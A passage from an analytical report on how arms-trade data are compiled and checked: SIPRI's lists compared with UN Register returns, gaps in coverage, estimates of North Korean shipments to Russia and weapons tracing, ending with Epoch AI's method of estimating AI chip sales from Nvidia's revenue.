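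A country can also import fewer weapons without arming itself less. China's imports fell by 72 percent, which took it out of the ten largest importers for the first time since 1991–95. George and colleagues link the fall to China's growing production of its own weapons, which SIPRI counts only if they are exported or made under a foreign license.

Close rankings deserve little weight. Germany, with 5.7 percent of world exports, ranks just above China, with 5.6 percent, and a small revision to either country's deliveries could reverse the order. Morocco has overtaken Algeria as Africa's largest importer, with 1.0 percent of world imports to Algeria's 0.9 percent, but Algeria's unverified deals with Russia could close that gap. Large percentage changes can also mislead. Poland's exports grew by 4,387 percent, but only from less than 0.05 percent of the world total to 1.0 percent. Ukraine received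 94 percent of Poland's exports.

Figures for single years are less stable than those for five-year periods. Germany's exports, for example, fell from 2.5 billion TIV in 2010 to 1.2 billion in 2011, which reflects the timing of deliveries more than the state of German industry. The 2026 fact sheet makes one comparison between single years, reporting that transfers to Ukraine were substantially lower in 2025 than in 2023 or 2024. Public information about cuts in American aid supports the finding that transfers fell, but American secrecy makes the size of the drop less certain.

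For future deliveries, George and colleagues count weapons instead of using TIV. They say these counts give only a rough indication of who the largest suppliers will be. At the end of 2025, the United States had 936 combat aircraft on order or preselected for export, compared with at least 180 for France and 88 for South Korea. The count treats every aircraft as equal and includes trainer aircraft that can also be used in combat, so South Korea's 88 aircraft would not necessarily amount to almost half of France's exports in TIV.

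## What comparisons of SIPRI's list with official reports found

The UN Register records numbers of weapons, so researchers who compare it with SIPRI's list count tanks and aircraft instead of adding up TIV. Laurance and colleagues made the first comparison in 1993, using governments' returns for 1992. They compared exporters' returns with importers' returns, then both with SIPRI's list for the same year. In an annex, they reproduce every line of every return and mark whether SIPRI listed the same transfer, so readers can recount the results.

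### Cross-checking the returns for 1992

By late September 1993, 78 governments had answered the UN's request, of which 24 listed exports and 37 listed imports. The researchers combined all 159 lines from the export forms with 33 lines from the import forms that no exporter had listed, for a total of 192 transfers. They treated two reports as matching if the numbers were within 15 percent of each other. For example, the 26 artillery pieces that France reported sending to Singapore matched the 24 that Singapore reported.

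| Result of the cross-check | Transfers | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Both states reported it, with similar numbers | 51 (27%) | 8,935 (12%) |
| Both states reported it, with different numbers | 17 (9%) | 2,985 (4%) |
| One state filed a return but left the transfer out | 73 (38%) | 7,527 (10%) |
| One state filed no return | 51 (27%) | 53,768 (73%) |
| Total | 192 | 73,215 |

These figures come from the study's detailed table. The executive summary gives slightly different counts, which add up to 194 transfers instead of 192.

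Missing returns explain only part of the poor result. Both governments had filed returns for 141 of the transfers, but they agreed on 51 of these, or 36 percent. In 73 cases, one government listed a transfer that the other left out. Germany, for instance, declared five deliveries totaling 6,462 rockets to Britain, France and Italy, but none of the three reported them. The researchers suspected a misunderstanding over procedure, perhaps because the countries produced the rockets jointly.

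The share of weapons confirmed depends heavily on one delivery of 50,328 Brazilian rockets to Saudi Arabia, which filed no return. Excluding those rockets raises the confirmed share from 12 to 39 percent. If Saudi Arabia had confirmed them, the share would have been about 80 percent. The researchers thought that counting weapons was more useful for early warning of an arms build-up, but one extra return could change the share so much that it is a poor measure of how reliably governments report.

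The study also states that cross-checking verified 90 percent of the tanks. That figure includes 329 tanks on which the two governments agreed and 1,241 on which their numbers differed. The United States declared sending 492 tanks to Greece, which reported receiving 347, and 577 to Turkey, which reported 416. Large numbers of American tanks clearly went to both countries, but 306 of the declared tanks appear only in the American return. Under the study's 15 percent rule, cross-checking confirmed the numbers for 19 percent of the tanks.

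Many of these tanks were surplus that NATO members passed on to Greece and Turkey after the 1990 treaty limiting forces in Europe. The United States was the exporter in nearly all the cases where the two numbers differed, and its NATO partners usually reported fewer weapons than it did. This suggests that they counted weapons differently.

Declarations that matched exactly could still contain a discrepancy. China and Pakistan both declared 97 tanks, and the study counts them as confirmed. But Pakistan added a remark that it had received 64 in 1992 and the other 33 at the beginning of 1993, so its figure matched China's only because it included tanks that arrived after the reporting year ended.

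### Sorting the records into five classes

SIPRI's list for 1992 had more than 800 entries, over four times as many as the Register. Most of the difference came from what each list covers. Only 418 of SIPRI's deals involved weapons in the Register's seven categories. Of these, 78 were for licensed production, which states are not asked to report to the Register as trade, and 197 were orders with no recorded deliveries that year. This left 143 entries for deliveries, fewer than the 192 transfers that governments had declared.

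Laurance and colleagues then sorted the records into five classes.

| Class of record | Example from 1992 |
|---|---|
| SIPRI counts the weapon, but the Register's categories exclude it | Armored recovery vehicles for the Netherlands |
| Both lists have the same type of weapon, in numbers within 10 percent of each other | Ten A-37 aircraft from the United States to Chile |
| Both lists have the same deal, but the numbers differ by more than 10 percent | Armored personnel carriers from the United States to Greece: 150 declared, 50 at SIPRI |
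| Only the Register has the transfer | 106 artillery pieces from China to Iran |
| Only SIPRI has the transfer, although the weapon fits the Register's categories | Armed helicopters from the United States to the Philippines |

The 10 percent rule is stricter than the 15 percent rule for comparing two governments' reports. It requires the numbers to be identical for deliveries of fewer than ten weapons, which are common for ships and aircraft.

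The study does not give a total for each class, so these counts of the 159 lines on the export forms come from the marks in its annex. SIPRI's list confirmed 16 lines. It included another 45, but with a different number, type or delivery year, or as licensed production. It had no delivery or order entry for 73. Ten lines described weapons that SIPRI does not count. The other 15 were too vague to compare, and most of these were American lines that gave only a number of "missiles and missile launchers".

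SIPRI therefore had some record of 61 of the 134 lines that could be compared, or 46 percent. It had a record of 17 of the 24 lines for combat aircraft but only 7 of the 25 for artillery. Some of the missing transfers were trivial, such as obsolete British armored vehicles for museums. SIPRI may have entered a few others under an earlier year.

### Differences in the number of weapons

The total number of weapons in each category shows the same contrast between aircraft and artillery.

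| Category | Declared to the Register | On SIPRI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,733 | 1,964 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 1,625 | 618 |
| Large-caliber artillery | 1,676 | 564 |
| Combat aircraft | 270 | 447 |
| Attack helicopters | 40 | 63 |
| Warships | 33 | 14 |
| Missiles and missile launchers | 67,838 | 1,590 |

The largest difference is in missiles, and it comes mostly from definitions. The Register includes unguided rockets with a range of at least 25 kilometers, which SIPRI left out. Brazil's 50,328 rockets for Saudi Arabia were ammunition for the ASTROS II, a vehicle that fires many rockets in quick succession. Brazil had declared them as artillery, and the researchers moved them to the missile category. Leaving them as artillery would have made the Register's artillery total about 30 times as large. Excluding these rockets, another 384 that Brazil sent to Qatar, and 13,350 from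 Germany reduces the Register's missile total to 3,776. That figure still includes 1,212 items from the United States to Bahrain, which the researchers judged to be mainly rockets.

Governments reported artillery deliveries that were missing from SIPRI's list. Bulgaria declared 210 pieces for Syria, France 175 for Saudi Arabia and China 106 for Iran, which together account for 44 percent of the gap between the two artillery totals. The omission of the French delivery is the most surprising, because public sources usually covered France's exports well. SIPRI also missed artillery and armored vehicles that Romania declared for Moldova. Syria, Saudi Arabia and Iran filed no figures for these imports, so the exporters' own declarations were the only evidence for the three largest deliveries.

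SIPRI's total for combat aircraft is higher partly because of disagreement over which trainers count. The Register covers aircraft equipped to use weapons and excludes basic trainers, but governments decide which aircraft qualify. Switzerland delivered PC-9 trainers to Thailand, Brazil delivered Tucanos to Colombia and Czechoslovakia delivered L-59 jets to Egypt. None of these governments declared the aircraft. By contrast, Britain and South Korea both declared ten British Hawk jets that South Korea described as for training only.

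Laurance and colleagues point out that armed forces in Iraq, Guatemala and Myanmar had used armed PC-7 and PC-9 trainers extensively. A neighboring state might reasonably ignore a few of these aircraft, but they can be important against rebels who have no air defenses.

SIPRI's aircraft total also contained mistakes. After wide press coverage of the sale, SIPRI listed 36 used Skyhawks from the United States to Argentina as delivered in 1992. Both governments correctly left them out of their declarations, since later reports indicated that the delivery would take place in 1993.

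Germany and South Korea reported the transfer of a submarine differently without either being wrong, because the Register lets each state use its own definition of when a transfer takes place. Germany, which built the submarine for South Korea, declared it as an export in 1992, when the parties signed the necessary documents. In early 1993 the shipyard still had the submarine, which was undergoing sea trials under the German flag. South Korea did not list it as an import for 1992, and SIPRI planned to record the delivery in 1993. If South Korea included the submarine in its next return and Germany did not, the two countries' returns would not match in either year.

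### Could the comparison have detected cheating?

Laurance and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of cheating, because they could explain every discrepancy in some other way. This does not rule out cheating, since governments could choose the date of a transfer and decide whether an aircraft counted as a combat aircraft. A government could have used this freedom to hide a sale, and its return would have looked like an honest one. The Register also had no procedure for asking a government to explain an omission.

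The study's annex includes SIPRI's estimate that China delivered 40 F-6 fighters to Bangladesh in 1992. China's return for that year listed 42 artillery pieces for Bangladesh but no aircraft, and Bangladesh filed no return. Uncertainty about trainers cannot explain the omission, because the F-6 is a fighter. SIPRI may have had the wrong year or number, since it put both the order and the delivery in brackets, or China may have left the aircraft out deliberately. The comparison alone cannot show which explanation is correct, and the study's discussion does not mention the case.

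The transfers that governments declared give a rough estimate of how often SIPRI would have caught an omission. SIPRI had a record of 46 percent of the comparable export lines, so if an exporter had secretly left out one of them at random, SIPRI's list would have exposed it less than half the time, and only 28 percent of the time for artillery. These estimates are probably too high for real concealment, because a government that hides a sale from the UN is likely to keep it out of the press as well. If China had left out its artillery exports to Iran, neither SIPRI's list nor an Iranian return would have revealed them.

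The comparison could detect the omission of a widely reported weapon, especially an aircraft, or an exporter's omission of weapons that the importer had declared. It was unlikely to detect a quiet sale of land weapons to a state that filed no return. The 1992 evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that researchers did not need to assume deception to explain the mismatches they found. The comparison could still have missed a good deal of deception.

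### Later checks found similar problems

SIPRI's researchers later repeated the exercise on a smaller scale in a September 2015 commentary on the returns then available (SIPRI 2015). These included 50 transfers for which both governments had filed returns. The two reports matched exactly in 5 cases and gave different numbers in 6. In the other 39, one government had left the transfer out. The table compares these results with the 1992 study and with Wezeman's review of the returns for 2017.

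| Returns | Cases where both states had filed | Matches | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 1992 | 141 transfers | 51 (36%) | 15% |
| Available in September 2015 | 50 transfers | 5 (10%) | None |
| For 2017 | 81 export lines | 20 (25%) | About 25% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the 2015 check allowed no difference in numbers and many returns had not yet arrived. But Wezeman's test was easier to pass than the first one, since it allowed larger differences and excluded museum pieces and other irrelevant items, yet it produced fewer matches than in 1992. There is no sign that governments reported more consistently as they gained experience.

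The returns for 2017 contradict each other more directly. Exporters named 86 states as recipients of their weapons, and of the 33 that filed returns, 15 reported importing nothing. Some of these contradictions probably involve items outside the Register's definitions, or weapons that crossed a border only for repair or destruction, since about a quarter of all export lines that year were for such items. Among more important weapons, exporters declared 154 attack helicopters, and none of these deliveries matched an importer's report.

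The US returns for 2013 and 2014 overstated some deliveries and omitted others. The United States declared 20 F-16 fighters for Egypt in 2013, but public reports indicated that it had delivered only 8 before it suspended most military aid, and that the other 12 did not arrive until mid-2015. The returns included a Second World War fighter for a British museum but left out two missile-armed ships for Egypt and 12 F-16s that went to Oman in 2014. They also listed anti-ship missiles for India but not the five P-8I patrol aircraft that were to carry them.

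These omissions were probably not attempts at secrecy, because other US government agencies or the manufacturers had already published the deliveries, which is also how SIPRI could find them. Outsiders can catch more mistakes in a government's UN return when that government publishes a lot elsewhere, so a secretive government's return may look more accurate only because there is less to check it against. The number of known errors is therefore a poor guide to which governments report honestly.

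In its return for 2014, Britain declared 8 Typhoon fighters for Saudi Arabia, but the manufacturer, BAE Systems, reported delivering 11. The British government explained that its figure was an annual average based on export licenses valid for several years, not a count of deliveries. Britain also left out a frigate for Oman and had never declared its Storm Shadow cruise missiles for Saudi Arabia. As with the Russian tanks in Belarus, neither the exporter nor the importer declared an armed patrol ship that Britain had supplied to the Irish navy. Ireland also listed six machine guns, imported for testing, as battle tanks.

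A 2024 study by Wezeman and colleagues covered a longer period, comparing Southeast Asian states' returns for 1992 to 2022 with open sources. The region's 11 states had filed 137 returns in total, though Myanmar, a substantial importer, had never filed one. Every return that listed transfers gave the number of weapons, unlike Sweden's returns, which for years had marked missile exports as "classified". The study found no case in which a Southeast Asian state had systematically left out all its trade with a particular partner, but this does not show that the returns included every delivery.

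The same study found that Russia had never declared any exports to Algeria or Egypt, although other official Russian sources clearly identified such exports. A mistaken delivery date could explain one missing shipment, but not the absence of two large customers for three decades. Comparing returns over many years can therefore expose selective reporting that the 1992 study's single year of data could not have shown. It does not reveal the motive, but Russia may have promised its customers confidentiality at the UN while its officials felt free to discuss the sales elsewhere.

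### Falling participation and partial recovery

The number of states that file returns limits what anyone can cross-check. Bromley and Holtom, in SIPRI's 2011 yearbook, reported a fall from 117 returns for 2005 to 72 for 2009. Nearly all of the fall was in "nil" returns, filed by states with nothing to declare, which dropped from 71 to 30. Returns listing transfers fell from 46 to 42, so the Register lost less information about arms deliveries than the total suggests.

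The number of exporters reporting actual transfers stayed fairly steady even when total participation was very low. In Wezeman's count, 78 states reported for 1992, of which 24 listed exports and 37 listed imports. For 2017, only 48 reported, of which 29 listed exports and 30 listed imports. Of those 48 reports, 36 came from Europe and only one each from Africa and the Middle East. Reports from importers were therefore scarcest in some of the regions where tensions were high and outsiders had most reason to want a check. In Southeast Asia, Singapore was the only state to report for 2015 and for each year from 2017 to 2020.

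Some states have stopped reporting for political reasons, as when China suspended its reporting in 1998. Officials in Southeast Asia also described administrative difficulties to Wezeman and colleagues. The UN usually requests reports in February and sets a deadline at the end of May, but the information is spread across several agencies. When experienced staff change jobs, their successors may not know how earlier reports were prepared or why the state reported at all.

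Some states had the figures but did not send them to the UN. Bromley and Wezeman found that 33 states filed a report for 2018 under the Arms Trade Treaty but not with the UN Register. The treaty's reporting form now has a box that states can tick to let the UN reuse their report for the Register. According to Nijs, 41 of the 70 states that had filed treaty reports for 2025 by late August 2026 had ticked the box.

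This probably helped participation recover. As of August 23, 2026, the UN had made available 72 returns covering transfers in 2025, compared with 76 for 2024, 72 for 2023, 79 for 2022 and 65 for 2021. These figures are grouped by year of transfer, so they differ from the UN's count of 75 reports received during 2025, which mostly concerned earlier transfers. The total for 2025 is likely to rise as late returns arrive, but 72 is only 37 percent of UN members.

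More returns do not necessarily mean more evidence about past deliveries, because some returns partly describe a state's plans. UNODA also accepts a "rolling" nil return, which stays valid for three years if a state does not intend to import or export major weapons during that time. Luxembourg filed one in 2017 that covered both 2016 and 2017, and Wezeman included it in the total for 2017.

Laurance and colleagues calculated, using SIPRI's values, that the exporters that filed returns to the Register for 1992 accounted for 98 percent of the arms trade. They counted all the exports of any country that had filed, whether or not its return listed them. Under this method, American exports in later years would have been counted in full despite the F-16s missing from the returns. The 98 percent is therefore an upper limit on how much of the trade exporters declared, at least for the transfers SIPRI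 knew about.

### When SIPRI's figures come from the returns

SIPRI published its list for 1992 before the UN released the governments' returns for that year, an advantage that later comparisons often lack. When SIPRI's figure matched a return in the 1992 comparison, SIPRI had therefore reached it without seeing the return, even if its public sources often got their information from governments.

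Laurance and colleagues then announced that SIPRI would use the returns to correct its data. This was sensible, since the returns often had better information. For example, SIPRI had estimated that Greece received 50 American armored personnel carriers in 1992, while both governments reported 150. Changing SIPRI's figure to 150 would make its list more accurate, but someone who later compared the list with the returns could mistake the resulting match for independent confirmation.

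The same difficulty affects more recent data. Malaysia's return for 2021 listed 6 attack helicopters from the United States and 48 missiles from Norway. It described the missiles only as surface-to-surface, but Wezeman and colleagues used other public sources to identify them as probably Naval Strike Missiles, which can hit ships and land targets. Their table of Malaysia's imports in 2019–23, which draws on SIPRI's database, also shows 6 attack helicopters and 48 missiles or launchers. The table does not show whether SIPRI found these numbers independently or took them from the return, so the match adds little confidence in Malaysia's figures.

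This circularity is most serious for weapons that the press seldom covers. If a government declares the wrong number of fighter aircraft, as the United States did for Egypt, SIPRI has a fair chance of finding reports that contradict it. But for howitzers, the government's declaration may be the only source, in which case SIPRI would repeat any mistake and its database would appear to support the declaration.

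Adding more official documents does not solve the problem. When a state lets the UN reuse its treaty report, the two documents contain the same figures. Even when states filed the two reports separately for 2017, Wezeman found only marginal differences between them. A treaty report, a UN return and a SIPRI entry may therefore agree because all three are based on one ministry's count. The treaty reports are also becoming harder for outsiders to examine. According to the Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat, the share open only to the treaty's members rose again, to 31 percent of the reports for 2024.

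Differences between SIPRI's list and official reports are more informative than matches. If SIPRI keeps a different figure after a government's report becomes public, SIPRI's researchers may have seen evidence that the report is wrong. They may also have used a different definition or not yet updated the entry, so a difference is a reason to check the sources.

Researchers can partly avoid the circularity by using SIPRI's early releases. SIPRI released its data for 2025 in March 2026, almost three months before governments' returns for that year were due, so most of its figures for 2025 could not have come from those returns. A researcher who saved the March release could compare it with the returns when they appeared, before SIPRI had used them to revise its list. The comparison would be less accurate, because SIPRI's first figures for a country can change a great deal a year later. The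 March release could also contain numbers that the same government had announced in some other way.

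## What arms databases miss, and how other compilations fill the gaps

SIPRI's database covers only major arms, the large weapons and components the institute has chosen to count, because SIPRI considers public information inadequate for tracking every kind of military equipment. The database leaves out small arms such as rifles, nearly all ammunition, artillery under 100 millimeters in caliber, trucks, support equipment, most components, repair services and technology transfers.

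The limits on what counts can look odd. A portable anti-aircraft missile counts because it is guided. A launcher for 122-millimeter rockets counts as artillery, but the unguided rockets it fires are excluded.

These exclusions are easy to allow for because SIPRI publishes them. SIPRI doesn't count rifles, so a country with none in the database may still have received some. If the database shows no howitzers, it is harder to know why, because SIPRI counts howitzers but only if someone reports the transfer. Either none were delivered or nobody reported the delivery.

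### Weapons that are hard to see

SIPRI's researchers believe they capture the great majority of transfers in the categories they cover, according to Perlo Freeman. Their information is best for large items, and they can sometimes confirm a delivery from photographs of a military parade on an enthusiast's blog. Missiles and lighter armored vehicles are harder to track because they are cheap and delivered in large numbers, and suppliers may not disclose the total. Even when the researchers know the total, they often have to guess how many were delivered each year, so SIPRI's figure for one year can be wrong when its figure for the whole contract is right. Its 1992 list had the same weakness in land weapons, omitting many artillery deliveries.

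The researchers may not know who supplied even a weapon as conspicuous as a combat aircraft. George and colleagues list one combat aircraft from an unknown source among the arms that Sudan's armed forces received in 2021–25, although they identify at least five suppliers of other weapons.

Transfers to armed groups are even harder to track. SIPRI (2025) reported that a lack of verifiable information made it difficult to assess in detail what Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis in Yemen had received. A year later, its table of exporters listed the Houthis as receiving 9.1 percent of Iran's arms exports. SIPRI gives every share below 10 percent to one decimal place, so the decimal is not a sign of better information.

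### Open and closed governments

The sources also vary by country. *Info on the arms trade* (2021), a guide by the British group Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), notes that China publishes no information on its arms exports and that some other states publish only a yearly total. The United States, Britain and the members of the European Union publish the most, but their data have serious gaps.

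The gap in Britain's license figures comes from "open" licenses, which let a company make repeated deliveries without a stated quantity or value. In the second quarter of 2017, Britain issued 33 ordinary licenses for Saudi Arabia, worth £836 million. It also issued or amended 11 open ones, which covered 216 categories of equipment. Britain granted £47 billion of ordinary licenses in 2008–19, while another British agency counted £82 billion of export contracts for 2009–18. CAAT compared the two totals and concluded that the license figures may show only about half of the trade.

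This unevenness can bias comparisons between countries. If SIPRI finds nearly all of one exporter's deliveries but only two-thirds of another's, it will overstate the more open country's share of the trade. A government that becomes more secretive will also appear to export less, even if it delivers as much as before.

### Russia's wartime imports in SIPRI's data

Russia has historically made most of its own major arms, but during its war against Ukraine it has imported weapons from Iran and North Korea. SIPRI's 2025 fact sheet lists Iranian one-way attack drones and missiles with a range of 100 kilometers, and North Korean artillery and missiles with a range of 450 kilometers. The North Korean deliveries violated a UN arms embargo. SIPRI still counts them because its rule against unauthorized transfers requires approval only from the two governments involved.

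These imports are tiny when measured in TIV. Russia received 0.5 percent of the world's arms imports in 2020–24 and 0.4 percent in 2021–25. Iran accounted for 0.3 percent of world exports in 2021–25, and 73 percent of that went to Russia, making up roughly half of Russia's imports. That leaves about 0.2 percent of the world total for North Korea and all other suppliers. North Korea's arms transfers to Russia therefore probably had a lower TIV than Denmark's arms exports.

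The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) gives a fuller inventory. Eleven governments formed the team in October 2024, after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea. The table compares the team's list with SIPRI's rules.

| North Korean support for Russia | Would SIPRI count it? |
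|---|---|
| At least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 | Yes |
| 170-millimeter self-propelled guns and 240-millimeter rocket launchers | Yes |
| Guided anti-tank missiles | Yes |
| Vehicles that carry reloads for the guns and launchers | Not if they are trucks |
| Up to 9 million shells and rockets in 2024 | No |
| More than 11,000 troops in late 2024 | No |

The shells all have a value of zero in SIPRI's data, but they probably mattered more to the war than anything SIPRI counts. *Brothers in Arms*, a 2025 commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, compared an estimate of North Korean deliveries with public reports of how many rounds Russia fired each day. It concluded that North Korea had supplied 29 to 40 percent of the roughly 14 million rounds Russia had fired since August 2023. Without them, Russia's average daily fire would have fallen from about 22,700 rounds to 13,500. The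 calculation doesn't subtract North Korean ammunition that Ukraine destroyed in depots, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

### Counting shells by counting ships

RUSI took its delivery figures from the Open Source Centre, a British research group that had studied satellite images of the North Korean port of Rajin and two Russian ports. By April 2025 the group had identified 64 voyages by four Russian ships. For 41 of them, it had images of the ships unloading in Russia. For the other 23 it had only images from Rajin, so it counted the containers loaded onto each ship and those left on the pier. It also built 3D models of the ships, which showed that each could carry 200 to 500 containers of munitions.

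No outsider saw inside the containers, so the analysts estimated the number of rounds by assuming that 60 percent of the crates held 122-millimeter shells, 25 percent held 152-millimeter shells and 15 percent held rockets. These proportions came from Ukrainian sources, so a key assumption depended on information from one side in the war. The analysts also assumed that half of the crates of 122-millimeter shells held one shell each and half held two.

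The Open Source Centre warned that its first count was conservative because the region has few days clear enough for satellite images, and a later count confirmed that it had missed voyages. IStories, a Russian investigative news site, obtained movement records for the four ships and worked with the Centre on the new count. *Inside the Pipeline* (IStories, 2026) reports at least 112 voyages between September 2023 and January 2026. IStories attributes 32 of the 48 additional voyages to the records it obtained. The Centre had presumably found the other 16 since its first count. For voyages without usable images, the analysts assumed an average load.

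| Estimate | Period | Voyages | Rounds | Rounds per voyage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Centre, April 2025 | August 2023 to March 2025 | 64 | 4.2–5.8 million | 66,000–91,000 |
| Unnamed government on the monitoring team, May 2025 | January to mid-December 2024 | 49 | Up to 9 million | Up to 184,000 |
| IStories and Open Source Centre, March 2026 | September 2023 to January 2026 | 112 | 8–11 million | 71,000–98,000 |

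The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team printed the first two estimates together without explaining why the government's figure is much higher even though it covers a shorter period. The government counted 49 voyages in less than a year, or just over four a month, and the 2026 recount also averages about four a month, so the estimates seem to differ mainly in how much each ship carried. The last column shows this as rounds per voyage.

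To deliver 9 million rounds in 49 voyages, every ship would have had to carry about 500 containers, the most that the Open Source Centre's models allowed, packed as densely as its highest estimate assumes. The government's "as many as 9 million" may be an upper limit. It may also include smaller ammunition that takes up less space, since the government's list of calibers begins with 82-millimeter mortar rounds. The government published no method, so outsiders cannot check either explanation.

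Official estimates from early 2024 were closer to the Open Source Centre's. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported at the time that South Korea's defense minister had put deliveries at more than 2.5 million rounds and that the White House had counted more than 10,000 containers. Together these figures imply about 250 rounds per container, compared with between 270 and 370 for the Open Source Centre's.

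The recount is stronger evidence of how many voyages took place than of how many shells arrived. Others cannot easily check even the voyages, because the movement records are not public. SIPRI, which uses only published sources, could cite the article but not examine the records behind it. A count of deliveries is also weak evidence of quality. In November 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that shipments had fallen by more than half, and that every second shell was going to a Russian factory for refurbishment.

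The ships' papers falsely listed more than 100 voyages to Busan in South Korea, and the Russian border service's database gave the same destination. South Korean port registers had no record of the ships docking there. In February 2024 a sailor posted a video tagged "Busan", but a navigation screen visible in it showed the ship near Rajin.

### Iranian drones made in Russia

It is hard to decide which country should count as the supplier of the Iranian drones. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a $1.75 billion deal that authorized Russia to make the drones at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. At first the factory assembled components directly from Iran. In July 2023 Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that examines weapons recovered in wars, inspected the remains of two drones in Ukraine and concluded from their design and components that Russia had begun producing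 its own version.

As with the Ukrainian-designed transport aircraft that Russia built, how SIPRI treats these drones depends on whether the license still applies. George and colleagues list drones from Iran but don't separate those that Iran shipped from any that Russia built.

The distinction could greatly change how large Iran's exports appear, because the factory reportedly makes more than 5,500 drones a month. CSIS also cites reports that China has supplied components and machine tools, and that North Korea has recruited up to 12,000 workers and engineers for the factory. SIPRI would not count any of this help.

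### Customs records and small arms

Governments' own reports on small arms are a poor substitute for SIPRI's list. The UN began inviting states to report small arms in 2003, and *Transparency in Transfers of Small Arms and Light Weapons* (Holtom 2008) examined the first four years. Fifty states reported almost 1 million weapons in total, which other sources showed to be only a fraction of the trade. China, Russia and the United States did not take part. Norway, Spain and Ukraine published figures elsewhere but did not send them to the UN. Germany and at least five other states reported licensed exports, some of which may never have been shipped.

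The UN's Comtrade database, which combines customs figures from different countries, covers guns and ammunition that SIPRI leaves out. Customs offices in both the exporting and the importing country record legal trade. The Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, has used customs data in its reports on the small arms trade.

Comtrade cannot give a total for the arms trade, however, because its product categories were not designed to measure it. One category combines guns, missiles and bombs with civilian firearms and ammunition, and another covers tanks. Military aircraft are mixed with civilian aircraft, and warships with other vessels. Perlo Freeman found that American exports in the two weapons categories came to $7.1 billion in 2016. By comparison, the US government's sales to foreign governments, which are only part of American arms exports, averaged about $16 billion a year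 in 2012–16, including services.

A customs database also depends on honest paperwork. Trade figures compiled from the papers of the ships carrying North Korean shells would have shown trips to South Korea.

### Two American government series

The US Congressional Research Service and the State Department have also each published estimates of the world arms trade in dollars. The State Department discontinued its publication, *World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers*, in the late 1990s and later revived it. Perlo Freeman reviewed the editions of both publications available in 2018, which covered years up to 2015.

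Both series had estimates for countries that publish nothing, and Perlo-Freeman had to use sources of this kind for China and Belarus. But neither series documented the origin of its figures, some of which may have come from American intelligence, so outsiders could not trace a figure they doubted back to a report or a delivery.

For 2015, the Congressional Research Service put the world total at $46.2 billion and the State Department put it at $192 billion, an even wider gap than for 2014. The difference came mainly from how they counted American companies' direct sales, for which the official data are poor. The Congressional Research Service left these sales out, while the State Department assumed that companies eventually delivered everything they had a license to export, including supplies for American forces stationed abroad. Perlo Freeman judged that the first method severely underestimated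 the total and the second massively overestimated it.

The series also disagreed with official European figures. The Congressional Research Service put Italy's deliveries in 2015 at $1.8 billion, half of the $3.6 billion in the EU's annual report. The EU figure has weaknesses, such as incomplete reporting by companies, but it covers deliveries under known licenses and uses a published list of military goods. The American figure had no published method, so Perlo Freeman could not find out why it was lower.

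### Evidence from recovered weapons

Field investigators from Conflict Armament Research inspect weapons that soldiers or police have captured or found, photograph them, and record the place and date. They also interview the people who hold the weapons and examine packaging and shipping documents. They can trace many items to a manufacturer by their serial numbers and other markings. The investigators do not base investigations on social media posts, because the origin of a photograph is often hard to verify and the markings are often not visible.

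This method can establish facts missing from a list of deliveries. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) describes a ballistic missile that hit Kharkiv on January 2, 2024. Investigators found more than 290 foreign electronic components in its remains, about half with readable date codes. Since a missile cannot be older than its newest part, they concluded that North Korea had assembled it no earlier than March 2023. It therefore reached Russia and was fired within about ten months of assembly.

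Four more missiles followed that summer. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024) matched their remains with parts from the earlier attacks. One missile, recovered on August 18, had parts marked "113", the number for 2024 in North Korea's official calendar. This was strong evidence that North Korea was still breaking the embargo and that Russia was not just using up an old stockpile.

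Investigators cannot tell from recovered weapons how many others were transferred. The organization had publicly documented only a handful of North Korean missiles by September 2024, while a government on the monitoring team reported at least 100 transfers that year. Investigators can also inspect only what someone has recovered and lets them examine. In Ukraine, they can reach the missiles Russia has fired, but not a North Korean howitzer behind Russian lines.

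The Small Arms Survey points out that identifying a weapon's manufacturer is often only the first step in finding out who supplied it. Inkstick's *Tracing Illicit Weapons in the Sahel* gives the example of weapons that authorities seized in central Niger in February 2022. They came from factories in Europe and Asia and were less than five years old, so they were not left over from Libya's old stockpiles. Most factory-made weapons circulating illegally in the region were first exported legally, and the point at which someone diverted them becomes harder to find over time. The original exporter's declaration could be accurate without showing how the weapons reached Niger.

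The electronic parts in the Kharkiv missile posed the same problem. Conflict Armament Research linked them to 26 companies in eight jurisdictions, with US companies accounting for three-quarters of the parts. It withheld the companies' names while it asked them to help trace the sales, so outsiders could not check its work. Many of the parts were commercial products that manufacturers sell through distributors in other countries, so investigators could not tell from the brand on a chip who had sold it to North Korea.

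## Counting AI chips from company accounts

SIPRI adds up individual deals, but chip buyers rarely publish theirs. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, instead uses what chip companies report earning to estimate how many chips they sold. It released its first sales estimates in January 2026, added estimates of who owns the chips in April, and in September estimated how much computing power the leading AI developers use.

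### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its data center revenue every quarter and separates computing from networking equipment. Epoch AI's researchers split the computing revenue among chip models, mainly using what Nvidia's managers tell investors. They then divide each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate how many chips were sold. Most of these inputs are uncertain, so the researchers give each one a range and repeat the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. They publish the median result and a 90% confidence interval, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

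In the quarter that ended on January 26, 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper, which includes the H100. The researchers estimated the price of a B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time, at $33,000 to $42,000. Dividing $11 billion by these prices gives between 262,000 and 333,000 chips, with a central value of about 295,000.

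Nvidia's quarter began in late October, so 65 of its 91 days fell in 2024. At a constant rate of sales, about 211,000 of the chips would fall in the last calendar quarter of that year. Epoch AI's published estimate is 201,198 (90% CI 171,886 to 234,850), probably a little lower because Epoch AI deducts a few percent of revenue for software and cloud services. The true number may be lower still, because Nvidia had only just begun shipping Blackwell and probably delivered more chips in January than in November.

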